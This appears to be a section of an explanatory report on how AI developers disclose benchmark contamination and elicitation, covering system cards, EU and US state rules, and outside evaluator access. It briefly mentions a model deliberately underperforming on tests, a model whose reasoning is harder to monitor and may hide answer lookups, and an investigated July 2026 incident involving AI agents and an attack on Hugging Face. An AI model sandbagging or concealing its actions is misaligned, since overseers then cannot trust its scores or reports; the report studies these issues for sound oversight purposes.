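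Nine of the 30 qualified. EleutherAI, AI2, Together AI and BigCode had released their data. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple had published an analysis or described how they filtered out test material. Google had reported on overlap for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but gave too little detail about the method to qualify. The survey found no analysis for the other 20, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek's model.

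The count of nine is generous, because three of the developers supplied the necessary information only after the researchers contacted them, and the survey didn't judge whether anyone's method was good. The survey gave GPT-4 credit, but Zhang and colleagues also use it as an example of a misleading claim. OpenAI had reported a strong result on Codeforces programming problems and said that there was no contamination. Outsiders then found that GPT-4 solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones. A difference in difficulty might explain some of the gap, but not all of it.

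Zhang and colleagues also tried to get developers to use the same benchmarks and software to calculate overlap, so that readers could compare the figures. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few developers adopted the method, since they had little incentive to.

The survey and the 2026 audit don't show whether reporting has improved or worsened, because the survey gave credit for overlap figures on any of a developer's published benchmarks, while the audit looked at one score per document. Still, none of the 12 system cards in the audit mentioned direct contamination for the score the coders examined.

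### What recent system cards add

Some recent releases are more precise. Google DeepMind gave the dates of the LiveCodeBench problems it used to test Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench held when it excluded problems that showed signs of memorisation. These disclosures help readers assess one or two routes of contamination on particular benchmarks.

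Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models show why a report has to specify the safeguards as well as the model. Each Fable and Mythos pair is one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has stronger protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. When those protections flagged a task, Claude Fable 5 could pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, refusals and model switching complicated independent tests of Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, only a separate log entry showed that the model had switched. Through the programming interface that most testers used, Fable 5 refused without switching, and the tester could either count the refusal as a failure or send the task to Opus 4.8. Some testers tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others measured what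 a customer would get.

The choice can change the score by several points. Suppose the safeguards flag 10% of tasks, Fable solves 80% of the rest, and Opus would solve half of the flagged ones. The score is 72% if refusals count as failures, 77% if Opus takes over, and 80% if the tester leaves out the flagged tasks. A report that gives any of these as "Fable's score" without explaining the rule could mislead readers.

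Anthropic was clearer about this with the next version. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, points out that the company listed Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 side by side in its results table. A footnote attributed a 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, which had interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Readers could therefore see how large one part of the elicitation shortfall was, which few reports show.

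Small errors in a system card can also mislead anyone trying to repeat a test. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the effort setting for Fable 5's best Vending-Bench result from "max" to "high". It also changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on several figures. A dated list of changes lets readers see which version of the card an earlier comparison relied on.

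Some gaps from 2025 remain. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the November system card, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the new model doesn't reach the company's second threshold for biological risk, but he wants to know what result would have crossed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the submitted work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Without a stated limit, readers can't tell how close 15 days is to the threshold, or whether slightly better elicitation would have changed the decision.

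OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, which bears only indirectly on contamination. If a model's reasoning shows less of what it is doing, a reviewer may be more likely to miss that the model looked up an answer. The log of commands and web pages then becomes more important.

A benchmark's owner may give a better account of a score than the model's developer does. For example, ARC Prize publishes results for both of its ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, so readers can see how much GPT-6.2 Astra's score depended on the harness.

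### The European rules

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and to document adversarial testing. Developers must also describe their evaluation methods and results in detail in technical documentation, which goes to regulators on request but not to the public. The Act doesn't prescribe a token budget, a number of attempts or a check for leaked test items.

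Another part of the Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which gives the public a little information about contamination. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the latest date of data collection, the main public datasets and the websites that supplied the most text. A reader can compare the collection date with the date of a benchmark. But a list of websites doesn't show which pages the developer kept, so it can't establish whether the training data included a particular test item.

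The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter sets much more specific elicitation requirements than the Act. Testers must use state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities, including the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. The code mentions adjusting computing budgets, scaffolds, tools and prompts, and fine-tuning the model. The elicitation effort must match both what likely misusers could do and how the model is expected to be used.

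These requirements still leave a lot to judgement because the code doesn't specify when developers can stop testing. Two developers could test the same hacking ability with budgets of 5 million and 50 million tokens, and each could argue that its effort matched a realistic attacker's.

Appendix 3 has no separate requirement on contamination, but it requires evaluations to be internally valid, meaning that flaws in the method shouldn't account for the results. A score inflated by leaked answers would not meet this requirement. The appendix also requires reproducibility and calls for giving evaluation teams suitable access to the model and relevant information, which can include training data. A team could use this access to search for test items, but the code doesn't require a figure for the overlap between test and training data or an entry for each route of contamination.

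Signatories to the code report their evaluations to the EU's AI Office, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. They have to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A company could therefore follow the code fully and still publish a score that outsiders can't interpret.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how they use outside evaluators. With each new model, they must publish summaries of those assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

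The law doesn't specify how to run the tests, and it doesn't mention elicitation or contamination. Because it covers catastrophic risks, it may not apply to a score on an ordinary programming benchmark. A developer can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why.

SB 53 could still affect test methods indirectly. Large developers have to follow their own published frameworks, and the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company commits in its framework to testing with the best available scaffold, using a weak one could break the law. A vague framework creates no such obligation, so companies that want to limit their legal risk have a reason to avoid specific commitments.

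New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by requiring developers to keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat their tests. Later amendments brought the law close to California's and seem to have removed this requirement. The records would have covered most of what a reader needs to know about elicitation, but developers would not have had to publish them.

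Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Unlike readers, an auditor could compare the budget and harness in a published report with the company's internal logs. How much the audits improve the tests will depend on the standard auditors apply. Auditors who check only whether a company followed its own framework will have little to say about elicitation if the framework barely mentions it.

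### What evaluators inside the companies can see

Outside evaluators contribute to system cards, but they don't always control what appears there. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and wrote a summary for the system card. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR had API access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on one test, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher.

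Evaluators based inside the companies can see more. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, so its assessors have somewhat less freedom than METR has at Anthropic.

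METR has already used internal information in a separate assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Nobody could get this estimate by testing the model from outside. METR's Mythos summary refers readers to the later assessment because that assessment drew on much more internal information.

The investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident shows how such access can be limited. Angulo and colleagues report that the three investigators spent six days at the company. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in credits to use OpenAI's models. The investigation covered the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, and the investigators relied on OpenAI for technical details of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI redacted some material, and the published report includes a statement that none of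 it was important to the conclusions.

Angulo and colleagues note that OpenAI's May 2026 playbook requires outside assessors to disclose the system they tested, the harness and tools, the elicitation methods and their checks on validity. They audited 12 system cards, and none met the full standard for elicitation on the score that the coders examined.

An evaluator with enough access could check an ordinary benchmark score by searching the training data for test items, confirming the training cutoff and finding out which prompts the developer tried and discarded. METR's assessment at Anthropic and the July investigation at OpenAI had other purposes. Readers will get this information only if the agreed scope of an evaluation includes it and the company allows the evaluator to publish the results.
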